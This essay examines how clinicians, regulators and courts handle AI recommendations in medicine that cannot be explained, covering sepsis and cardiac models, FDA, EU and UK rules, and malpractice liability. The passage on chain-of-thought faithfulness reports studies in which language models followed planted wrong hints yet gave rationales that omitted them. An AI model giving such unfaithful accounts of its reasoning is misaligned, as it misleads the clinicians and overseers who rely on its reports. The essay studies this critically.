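# Human oversight of clinical AI recommendations that clinicians cannot explain

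## Recommendations that clinicians cannot explain

An AI model in a hospital may recommend a diagnosis, test or treatment for a patient, and its recommendation may differ from what the treating clinician would do. Human oversight means that a person with the authority to refuse the recommendation reviews it before anyone acts on it. This review is fairly ordinary when the recommendation comes with reasons to check, but it often comes without any.

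One example comes from septic shock, in which an infection makes blood pressure collapse. Doctors first give norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, and may add a second drug, vasopressin, if the pressure stays too low. A patient four hours into shock might be receiving norepinephrine at 0.20 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, built and tested on past hospital records, that would typically recommend starting vasopressin at about this point. The doctors in those records typically waited until norepinephrine had reached 0.37, and they gave vasopressin to 31% of patients, whereas the model would have recommended it for 87%. The doctor treating this patient would therefore probably wait, even though the model recommends starting vasopressin, and someone has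 to decide whether to follow the recommendation.

A *recommendation* is advice from a model about one patient, which a clinician can follow or refuse. *Established practice* is what guidelines advise or what most clinicians do in comparable cases. For vasopressin, established practice is rather loose. *ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the guidelines suggest the drug when blood pressure stays inadequate on norepinephrine, and note that some clinicians start it at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 to 0.5. A *departure* is a recommendation that differs from established practice. A recommendation to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 is a mild departure.

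An *override* is a clinician's decision not to follow a recommendation. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* describes an American trial of a model that reads heart tracings. Clinicians in the trial received an email suggesting that they consider an ultrasound scan of the heart. Those who neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for refusing it got another email, so clinicians were expected to give a reason for an override. The model's report contained its result, a brief description of the algorithm and a phone number.

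An *unexplained recommendation* is one for which a clinician either has no reasons they can check or cannot know whether the reasons given are the real ones.

### No reasons at all

For each hour of a patient's stay, the vasopressin model produces one of two outputs, start or do not start. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which learns a sequence of actions by maximising a numerical reward and does not require a medical argument for them. *Augmenting the Transplant Team With Artificial Intelligence* (Clement and Maldonado, 2021) makes the same point about neural networks, whose hidden layers do not necessarily correspond to any process in the body. Such models may therefore contain no physiological explanation to extract.

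Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated which inputs most influenced the model's rule. The top four were the time since shock began, an organ failure score, the norepinephrine dose and the blood lactate level. Doctors can see all four too, so the ranking does little to explain why the model would start the drug when they would wait.

### Reasons that come afterwards

That ranking is a *post hoc explanation*, an account of a model's output produced after the fact, which may not reflect how the model reached it. Heat maps are another example. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) imagines a radiologist whose software gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of cancer and colours the part of the image that most influenced that estimate. When the patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, she has no answer. The colours show which area mattered, but not which features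 in it led to the estimate.

Current language models that reason in words also belong in this group, though this is easy to miss because their output looks like reasons. Such a model writes out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before its answer. These steps often improve the answer, but they may not accurately describe how the model reached it. Researchers call this kind of accuracy *faithfulness*. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to guide the decision. The explanation need not list every internal operation, but if a step could be negated without changing the answer, the model did not rely on that step.

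A model's explanation of its own answer can be plausible but incomplete. When researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, they found several processes running at once, including something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The answer was correct, but the description left out part of what had happened.

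Barez and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to the way these models compute. Many components work in parallel, often with several routes to the same answer, and a step-by-step explanation can follow at most one of them. Much of the direct evidence comes from smaller models, so it is uncertain how far this account applies to the largest ones. Training models to reason helps only partly. In one comparison they cite, explanations from a model with this training mentioned a planted hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a model without it.

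*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models from 2025, ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to give up to five reasoning steps and link each one to words quoted from the question. The researchers then blanked out the text linked to one step at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

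On its own that figure proves less than it seems to. Examination questions are full of redundant clues, and a doctor who lost one of five would often reach the same diagnosis from the other four. A second experiment is harder to explain away. The researchers added a line to the question naming a wrong option as the correct one. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy, which had been around 90%, fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it about half the time and followed it anyway in 80% of cases. These were blunt hints, and models trained to follow instructions may treat them as instructions. Still, a referral letter that names a suspected diagnosis is a hint of sorts, and a clinician reading the rationale would have had no way to tell that it had settled the matter. (Moving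 the correct answer to a fixed position, a trick that had swayed earlier models, had almost no effect on these three.)

A second model does not settle the question either. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compared models on 150 such examination questions and found that they can agree on an answer while reasoning quite differently. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that many products hide the original reasoning steps or show a summary written by a smaller model, so the clinician may not be reading the original steps.

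Some medical AI research nonetheless relies on the assumption that a model's written steps are a true account of how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues found 35 papers on medical AI among 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and in 14 of the 35, the method or the case for safety depended on that assumption.

One objection is that doctors rationalise too, and nobody requires a faithful record of their brain activity. Barez and colleagues answer that people can question a doctor's account and check it against other evidence, whereas users often accept a model's account as it stands. Another objection is that on hard problems the model needs the written steps to reach the answer, so they are part of the computation. That seems right for some tasks, but we cannot tell which ones from the text. The strongest practical objection is that a sound textbook argument helps a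 doctor verify a diagnosis even if the model based it on the case's resemblance to old ones.

I think, or rather the evidence suggests, that this last point holds within limits.

A clinician can check a written rationale as they would any argument, by asking whether the patient has the rash it mentions, whether the guideline it cites exists, and whether the conclusion follows. If the argument holds up, the clinician has their own reason for the conclusion and no longer depends on the model's. But a good argument is no evidence that the model reached its output soundly, and a factor missing from the rationale may still have determined the output.

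### Signals that nobody can see

A model can sometimes detect a pattern in a scan or tracing that people cannot see even when they know to look. An electrocardiogram traces the heart's electrical activity. A human reader can infer little from it about ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, but models can estimate whether that fraction is low. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) pooled three randomised trials with 37,467 participants. Clinicians who received the model's result found 36% more new cases of low ejection fraction than those who did not, or about one extra case for every 204 people screened.

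Most of the flags were wrong. In the two trials that reported the figure, roughly 20% and 34% of the flagged patients who went on to have a heart ultrasound had the condition. These errors matter less because the ultrasound is a safe and fairly quick *confirmatory test*, an independent examination that can show whether a recommendation was right. The clinician can use it to check a flag without seeing what the model detected.

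When an AI model flags pancreatic cancer before a tumour is visible, another look at the same scan may not settle whether it is right, and proof may come only with time. A Mayo Clinic model flagged 73% of the CT scans that radiologists had originally read as normal in patients who later turned out to have the disease. AuntMinnie's *AI algorithm beats radiologists at spotting early pancreatic cancer* reports that the study compared 219 such patients with 1,243 people who did not develop the cancer, and that the model found the signal an average of 475 days before diagnosis. Specialists also caught a fair number of the cancers themselves, since the model's detection rate was nearly double theirs, according to ScienceAlert's *AI can spot pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, study finds*.

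### Following too much and refusing too much

A clinician given unexplained advice can make two kinds of error. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. In a mammogram-reading study that Ankolekar cites, incorrect AI suggestions made radiologists more likely to reach the wrong diagnosis, whatever their experience. A *false rejection* is overriding a correct recommendation, for example when a doctor dismisses a heart-tracing alert because the patient seems well and a later ultrasound shows that the heart was already failing.

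*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that gives each of 100 nodules an 87% chance of cancer is well calibrated if about 87 are cancerous and overconfident if only 60 are. Good calibration helps a clinician judge how much to rely on a recommendation they cannot explain, but it describes a group of cases and cannot identify the 13 or so harmless nodules.

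### What a disagreement is worth

Clement and Maldonado observe that AI can improve outcomes only when it leads clinicians to decide differently than they would have without it. They add that neither agreement nor disagreement from experts proves whether a model is right.

Suppose a doctor and a model judge the same 1,000 cases, each with two options, one of them right. They agree in 900, and in those cases it makes no difference which of them the hospital follows, even when both are wrong. They disagree in the other 100, and because there are only two options, exactly one of them is right each time. Say the model is right in 60 of these and the doctor in 40.

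| Treatment of the 100 disagreements | Right decisions | Gain over the doctor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Never follow the model | 40 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 10 |
| Always follow the model | 60 | 20 |
| Perfect reviewer | 100 | 60 |

Always following the model corrects 60 of the doctor's errors and introduces 40 new ones, a net gain of 20. A perfect reviewer would accept all 60 corrections and reject all 40 new errors, for a net gain of 60. An imperfect reviewer's net gain is 60 minus the corrections they reject and the new errors they accept. A reviewer who rejects 20 corrections and accepts 15 new errors has a net gain of 25, only 5 more than always following the model. If the two kinds of mistake total more than 40, review does worse than always following the model.

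Overall accuracy obscures most of this. If the doctor and the model are both right in all 900 cases where they agree, the doctor scores 94% and the model 96%. That two-point gap doesn't show that perfect review would raise the doctor's score by six points. These calculations also treat every error as equally harmful, which is rarely true in medicine, but they still show why review is difficult. The reviewer has to distinguish the 60 cases where the model is right from the 40 where the doctor is right, and an unexplained recommendation looks the same in both.

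Oversight begins with legal requirements and with testing the model before it reaches patients. The hospital then decides who reviews which recommendations, sets the threshold for review and designs the alert. In each case, a clinician must then accept or refuse the recommendation, and research on why clinicians trust or reject such advice is most relevant to this decision. Only a record of many cases can show whether the review helps.

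## What regulators and courts require

Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all allow hospitals to use models that nobody can explain, but much of what their rules require depends on whether a clinician can check the model's recommendations. In the United States, this also helps determine whether a product needs a regulator's permission before sale. The clinician may be sued if the patient is harmed.

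### The American exemption for decision support

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some *clinical decision support*, which is software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. To be exempt, software must meet all four of the statute's criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. This guidance, dated 29 January 2026, does not bind makers, who may satisfy the statute in other ways.

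| Criterion | What the software must do | An example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Work without analysing medical images, signals from laboratory test devices or patterns from sensors | A model that reads heart tracings |
| 2. Medical information | Display, analyse or print information about the patient, or medical knowledge such as guidelines | A model that measures structures on a CT scan |
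| 3. Support for a professional | Advise a health professional without replacing or directing their judgement | An insulin dose calculator for patients |
| 4. Independent review | Enable the professional to review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it | A mammogram follow-up tool that does not disclose its key variables |

Software that fails any of these criteria remains a device. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, divides software into "device" and "non-device" categories, with only the first subject to device regulation. Exempt software can lose its status if the government formally finds it reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

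The heart-tracing model for low ejection fraction and the CT model for pancreatic cancer would be devices even if their outputs could be explained well, because they analyse signals and images. Independent review matters mostly for models that use data from the medical record, such as laboratory results, diagnoses and notes, and for language models that give advice.

The second criterion also makes it harder for software that departs from standard practice to qualify as non-device software. The FDA accepts patient information as an input only if well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance to care. A heart-risk calculator that uses weight, smoking and blood pressure can therefore qualify, but the same calculator remains a device if it adds genetic variants whose relevance nobody has established. A model that departs from practice because it uses a newly discovered predictor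 would remain a device for the same reason.

### What independent review means

The fourth criterion requires the maker to intend the professional to be able to review the basis of the recommendation and to decide on their own judgement. The statute does not require evidence that clinicians do this, although the FDA notes that some developers may need to test their product with users.

The agency recommends that the software or its labelling name the intended users and patients, and list the inputs with their relevance and required quality. It should also describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies. For each patient, the output should show relevant information and flag missing or unexpected data. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, and even if its maker treats it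 as a trade secret.

One of the FDA's examples closely resembles an unexplained recommendation. A model trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites uses a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, to list follow-up options. The situation is not urgent, and the doctor has the time and training to study the evidence. The FDA still considers the software a device because the doctor cannot tell which information from the record it uses, has no details on whether the development and validation data were independent, and does not learn which key variables influenced the recommendation.

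If the maker fixed all three faults but the model's inner workings stayed as obscure as before, the model's exemption would depend on what "basis" means. On a strict reading, the basis is whatever produced the recommendation, so a list of influential variables would be enough only if it was accurate and fairly complete. On a looser reading, the basis is any material from which a competent doctor could judge the recommendation, such as the inputs, the studies and a relevant guideline. The guidance partly supports both readings, because it calls for general information about data and validation but also describes a clear view of how the logic applied to the particular patient as helpful.

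The difference matters for language models because a written rationale that cites the right guideline could satisfy the looser reading even if the guideline had no influence on the model's answer. The FDA describes no test of whether stated reasons are the real ones. In the experiments with planted hints, explanations from two of the three commercial models almost never mentioned the hint that had influenced the answer. The strict reading seems closer to the words of the statute, which refer to the basis *for the recommendation*. Until the FDA or a court settles which reading applies, a hospital should not take a product's exempt status as evidence that its explanations are faithful.

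### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

Covington, another law firm, writes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the previous version of the guidance, from 2022, drew criticism, partly over software that gives a single answer instead of a list of options. The FDA still holds that a specific treatment output or directive fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other requirement, the agency now intends to exercise *enforcement discretion*, meaning that it will not enforce the device rules against the software, even though it is still legally a device.

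The distinctions in the examples are fairly fine. Software may recommend one approved antibiotic on the basis of symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, but not if it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. It may assign a patient with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway, but not a patient with acute back pain after an injury, who may need immediate treatment.

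This concession will rarely apply to a recommendation that departs from established practice. If most clinicians would do something else for the same patient, there are normally at least two options that somebody considers appropriate, and the maker would have to argue that established practice is inappropriate. The concession also keeps the independent-review criterion, so a single recommendation does not qualify if clinicians cannot review the reasons for it.

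The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the independent-review criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for a recommendation. Its examples include an alarm for sepsis or stroke, a tool that recommends an antidote for poisoning with the heart drug digoxin, and software that predicts whether a patient with heart failure will need to go into hospital. A calculator of future heart risk can qualify for enforcement discretion, but not if it predicts an event within 24 hours.

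The 6 January version still said that urgent software also failed the third criterion, which lawyers writing in National Law Review suspected was an oversight. The FDA removed the remark on 29 January. The change has little practical effect because such software still fails the fourth criterion, and the same lawyers observed that many health care settings could count as time-critical.

This rule reflects the FDA's concern about automation bias, which the agency defines to include both following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. Reviewing recommendations cannot catch the second error, because there is no recommendation to review. The FDA holds that the bias grows when people must act quickly, citing a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. That is rather weak support for a rule about hospitals, though the basic point about time is hard to dispute.

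The vasopressin model would almost certainly count as a device under these criteria if a company sold it for bedside use. The decision is urgent, and the model gives a single output. Its maker could not claim that only one option is appropriate, because clinicians disagree about when to start the drug.

### What a regulated model must show

General device law, not the guidance on decision support, sets out what a maker must prove about a device. It sorts products by risk. The maker of a moderate-risk product usually has to show that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. New kinds of low- or moderate-risk product go through the De Novo route. The highest-risk products need full approval, for which the maker must provide reasonable assurance, normally from clinical studies, that the device is safe and effective.

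None of these routes requires an explanation of each output. In 2023, for example, the FDA cleared Anumana's model for detecting low ejection fraction from heart tracings. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices from January 2025, the FDA asks makers to describe the model and its data, report performance in relevant groups of patients and tell users about its limitations. Makers can do all of this for a product whose outputs cannot be explained.

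American law therefore accepts evidence of performance in place of reasons, which seems sensible. However, software that gives reviewable reasons may reach patients without any FDA review of whether it works, so a maker who wants to avoid the review has a motive to add reasons to the product. If those reasons are post hoc explanations of doubtful accuracy, the clinician loses the protection of FDA review and gains little in return. Even when the FDA does review a product, the maker can often use results from past scans or records to show substantial equivalence, and these results do not measure whether doctors who use the model treat their patients better.

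The FDA is weighing whether AI-enabled devices need a new regulatory framework, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform, because hospitals can hardly find the flaws in a black-box system on their own. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, prefers the current approach and opposes monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

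### The European Union

The EU regulates medical AI through device law and the AI Act. Device law consists of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and a companion regulation for laboratory tests, the IVDR. Under the MDR, a maker must show through a clinical evaluation that the product performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds duties for *high-risk* systems. A medical device that contains AI is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale, as it does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

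Four articles of the AI Act are directly relevant to unexplained recommendations. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for the system must state its accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", the technical features that help to explain its output. That qualification allows for a system that has no such features.

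Article 14, on human oversight, requires the maker to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital could fulfil these duties with a model that gives no reasons, provided its clinicians know how often and in which patients the model fails, and can refuse its advice.

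Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision about them, and of the main elements of that decision. The right covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as triage of emergency patients or decisions on eligibility for public health services. It does not cover a system that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device, so it probably would not help the patient in Ankolekar's example, who asked why the computer thought that her lung nodule was cancer. Even where the right applies, a hospital could probably satisfy it by explaining how the doctor used the output, without explaining how the model produced it.

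European data protection law has a separate right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a credit scoring case that this requires an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied. But the right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it normally doesn't apply when a doctor genuinely reviews the recommendation. Patients therefore have the weakest claim to an explanation of the model's reasoning when a clinician is supposed to have checked that reasoning.

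Makers have to comply with both medical device law and the AI Act, as the law firm DLA Piper explains in *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates*. They can combine the paperwork, and the same outside body can assess the product under both laws.

In March 2026, the European Parliament voted to move products such as medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*. The change was proposed as part of the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act. The Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to products in Section B and take effect only through later changes to the product's own law. The final text kept medical devices in Section A, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* notes that machinery did receive an exemption from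 direct application.

For medical devices the Omnibus mainly changed the timetable:

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices and other regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Stand-alone uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms the new dates. The old date for devices was set by the provision on regulated products, which always had a later starting date than the Act's general one of 2 August 2026. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* gives the general date for devices instead. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt until their makers change the design significantly. European hospitals may therefore use unexplained models for years before the AI Act's oversight duties apply to them, though device law already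 applies.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates medical software in Great Britain under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which require evidence of safety and performance but give no specific right to an explanation. Northern Ireland follows EU device law. In September 2025 the agency set up a national commission to recommend a new framework for AI in health care.

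NHS clinical safety standards require both the maker of a health IT system and the organisation that uses it to keep a hazard log and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. The log could reasonably include the risk that a doctor rejects a correct recommendation, as well as the risk that a doctor accepts a wrong one. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a significant decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it, and keeps tighter limits on such decisions when they rely on health data. If a doctor approves every output without looking at the case, that may not count as meaningful involvement.

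### The standard of care

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to prove that the care fell below an accepted standard and that this caused harm. American courts ask what a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty would have done, and usually rely on expert witnesses for the answer. English courts have held since *Bolam* in 1957 that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support the doctor's actions. Since *Bolitho* in 1997, a judge can reject that opinion if it has no logical basis.

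Both tests favour established practice. A doctor who follows a departure has to defend unusual treatment, and if the recommendation was unexplained, they may have no medical argument to offer except that the model is usually right. Price, Gerke and Cohen worked through the consequences for American doctors in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019). When a model recommends a departure, there are four possible results:

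| | The model was right | The model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows the departure | Patient does well, no claim | Patient harmed by unusual care, doctor exposed |
| Doctor keeps to usual care | Patient harmed, but usual care protects the doctor | Patient does well, no claim |

On this analysis, a doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits should reject every recommendation that departs from usual care. In the earlier example, the doctor and the model disagreed in 100 cases and the model was right in 60. Suppose the doctor's choice is usual care each time. If the doctor always rejects the model's recommendation, 60 patients get the wrong treatment, but few of them have a good legal claim. If the doctor always follows it, only 40 get the wrong treatment, but any who are harmed have a stronger claim. Price and colleagues concluded that the legally safest use of AI is to confirm what the doctor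 already meant to do. The law would then discourage doctors from making the changes through which a model can improve care.

The standard of care can change. If guidelines adopt the model's approach or most hospitals begin to follow it, that approach becomes established practice, and doctors who reject it take on the legal risk. This takes time, so it does not help the first doctors who have to decide whether to follow the model.

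### What mock jurors do

Experiments suggest that lay people don't judge quite as that table predicts. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), gave each person in a representative sample of 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a case. An AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. The participants then judged whether the doctor's decision was reasonable.

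When the system recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice fared better than those who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, doctors who rejected the advice and provided standard care gained no similar protection. The participants apparently considered both whether the treatment was standard and whether the doctor had followed the advice, and these factors conflicted when the system recommended non-standard care.

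A later experiment concerned a doctor who missed something that a model found. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to consider a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. Within each case, only the AI's role varied. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient.

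| What the AI did | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Compared with using no AI, disagreeing with a model that turned out to be right reduced the share of participants who sided with the radiologist by about 17 percentage points in one case and 14 in the other. Agreeing with a model that was also wrong made no significant difference. Participants who were told how often the AI was wrong tended to be more favorable to the radiologist. A hospital that records a model's false alarms may therefore protect its doctors as well as its patients.

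These studies have clear limits as guides to real trials. The participants read short summaries alone, whereas jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together. Many claims never reach a jury. The radiology experiment also does not involve a departure in treatment, since any radiologist would have wanted to find the bleed. Still, the results cast doubt on the idea that refusing a recommendation is always legally safe. A doctor may reasonably fear a lawsuit whether they follow an unexplained recommendation or reject it.

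### Who else might be responsible

A contract can partly settle who is liable before any patient is involved. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer's licence left final medical decisions to doctors. That clause sounds like a safeguard for patients, but it also protected the developer from being held liable.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, issued a framework on liability in October 2026. It divides responsibility among doctors, developers and the health systems that deploy AI, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. The framework also targets indemnification clauses, which let a vendor pass the cost of claims to its customers. The AMA says clear accountability would protect patients and support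 responsible innovation. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA does not think doctors should have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Developers would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose performance data and limitations. A hospital or insurer that requires a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result. One of the AMA's examples is a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, when the doctor may have no way to verify the inputs.

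*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a medical review, describes how responsibility could be divided in practice. Developers would define the intended use, document limitations and validate updates. Health care organisations would handle procurement, local evaluation, training, monitoring and incidents. Clinicians would interpret the output in the context of the patient. This division gives each task to the party able to do it, which is better than giving every task to whoever acted last.

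The AMA is an interested party, and its positions are not easy to reconcile. In June 2026 it adopted policies that call physician oversight essential whenever AI is used in patient care. Hearing Review's *AMA Adopts New Policy for Transparency in AI Tools for Medical Care* describes an earlier policy, based on a report warning that unexplainable algorithms remove the clinician's training and expertise from the decision. Doctors who insist on the final say will find it hard to disclaim all responsibility for the decision. They can consistently seek both the final say and legal protection if the protection covers only what a careful doctor could not have discovered. A doctor who ignored an obvious contraindication would remain liable, but one who could not have known that the model had used an outdated diagnosis would not.

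Some laws are already shifting liability towards developers. UC Davis professor Martin Hilbert told Bettelheim that courts around the United States are concluding that companies bear responsibility for what their AI systems do. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient can show that it is likely. Patients harmed by an unexplainable model may be among the first to need that rule.

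### Does clinician review shift responsibility to doctors?

*Clinician in the loop* (2026), a *BMJ* article by Toro-Tobon and colleagues, begins with an endocrinologist who judges a cyst on a patient's thyroid ultrasound to be harmless. An AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. Accepting the output could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Rejecting it means extra documentation and reassurance for the patient, and if the tool was right, the patient's diagnosis is delayed and the doctor faces a claim.

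One argument is that clinician review, which regulators and the World Health Organization recommend as a safeguard, allows AI to spread quickly but works only if busy clinicians can reliably detect the errors of complex systems while caring for patients. If they cannot, the argument goes, review mostly determines who takes the blame. *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) warns that the nearest human operator may be held liable for failures they have little control over. A *Lancet* viewpoint, summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), similarly describes oversight that becomes cursory approval under time pressure.

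The American exemption supports this argument. Exempt software escapes FDA review partly because a professional can check its recommendations, so the doctor's review takes the place of the regulator's. The FDA also accepts that doctors cannot do such a review in urgent cases. The argument seems weaker for regulated devices, whose makers have to show that the devices perform adequately whether or not a clinician catches their errors. According to the paper itself, diagnostic AI in radiology is regulated, while many risk scores in emergency departments and general-purpose models in primary care are not.

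The best reply to criticism of human review is that most of it is correct, but the fault lies in how hospitals organise review. A commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, presented in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, lists four conditions under which human judgement can protect patients: the reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess the output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. A hospital can provide all of these, though doing so takes resources. The reply is stronger if review is separated from liability. A doctor can be the right person to review a recommendation without guaranteeing the product behind it, just as a pharmacist who checks prescriptions is not responsible for a manufacturing fault in the pills.

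Patients also want a doctor to check AI recommendations. In a survey cited by the gastroenterology review, 92.3% of patients thought an endoscopist's oversight was necessary. Focus groups in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* expected clinicians to protect them from AI mistakes. These views are a good reason to keep a doctor involved, but they are not evidence that the doctor will catch the mistakes.

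When a model's recommendations are unexplained, time and authority alone do not help a reviewer tell which of the unexpected ones are good. An endocrinologist assessing a nodule is relatively well placed, since they can form their own view and order a biopsy. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that AI alone can outperform doctors who have access to the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, though such tasks do not reflect the breadth of clinical work.

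The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) sets out two steps proposed by the legal scholar Nicholson Price. As long as clinicians remain involved, regulators and hospitals should give them clear and limited tasks, with training and support. In the longer term, regulators should evaluate some AI systems as tools that work without constant supervision, particularly for places with few clinicians. Utah already lets software renew some prescriptions in a pilot. H.R. 238, a US bill introduced in January 2025, would allow AI to qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA has cleared or approved it. Clinicians would then not have to review each prescription, so patients' safety would depend much more on the evidence the maker gave the FDA.

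## Testing a model that departs from practice before it is used

Testing usually begins with old hospital records, because analysing them is cheap and puts no patient at risk. How much these records can show depends on what the model recommends.

If a model recommends a diagnosis, researchers can often check it against patient records. The Mayo Clinic researchers ran their model on old CT scans and already knew which patients had later developed pancreatic cancer. Treatment recommendations are harder to check because the records contain only the result of the treatment the doctor chose. Suppose the vasopressin model would have started the drug four hours into septic shock, but the doctor started it after nine. The record shows only how the patient did after nine hours, so researchers have to use other patients to estimate how this one would have done after four. The outcome of a decision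 that nobody made is called a *counterfactual*.

### Why records say least about the largest departures

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating from past records how patients would have fared under a treatment rule that nobody followed. The simplest version is to find patients whose doctors happened to do what the model would have recommended and check their outcomes.

The further a model departs from practice, the less evidence patient records contain for testing it. If doctors usually do what the model recommends, the records include plenty of patients treated that way, but the model would change little. If doctors do so for only 5% of patients, the evidence comes from those patients, who probably differ from the rest in some way that made their doctors act unusually. If doctors have never done so for comparable patients, the records contain no evidence, and any estimate is an extrapolation.

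Developers can restrict a model to treatments that a reasonable share of doctors already use. This makes the model easier to test, but it excludes large departures from current practice that might have been improvements.

### The mathematics of matching records

Patients whose care happened to match the model's rule may not be typical. *Weighted importance sampling*, a common method of off-policy evaluation, tries to correct for this by giving more weight to patients whose matching care was unlikely. The calculation has three steps:

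wᵢ = ∏ₜ [ π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ) / b(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ) ]

Gᵢ = Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ rᵢₜ

V = Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i, t | The patient, and the number of the decision (1 for the first hour, 2 for the second, and so on) |
| sᵢₜ | The patient's recorded condition at that decision |
| aᵢₜ | What the doctor did |
| b | The probability that doctors take this action in this condition, estimated from the records |
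| π | The probability that the model's rule takes the same action: 1 or 0 if the rule always gives a single answer |
| wᵢ | The patient's weight, found by multiplying the ratios for all decisions (∏ means "multiply", Σ means "add up") |
| rᵢₜ | The reward after that decision, for example a penalty if the patient dies |
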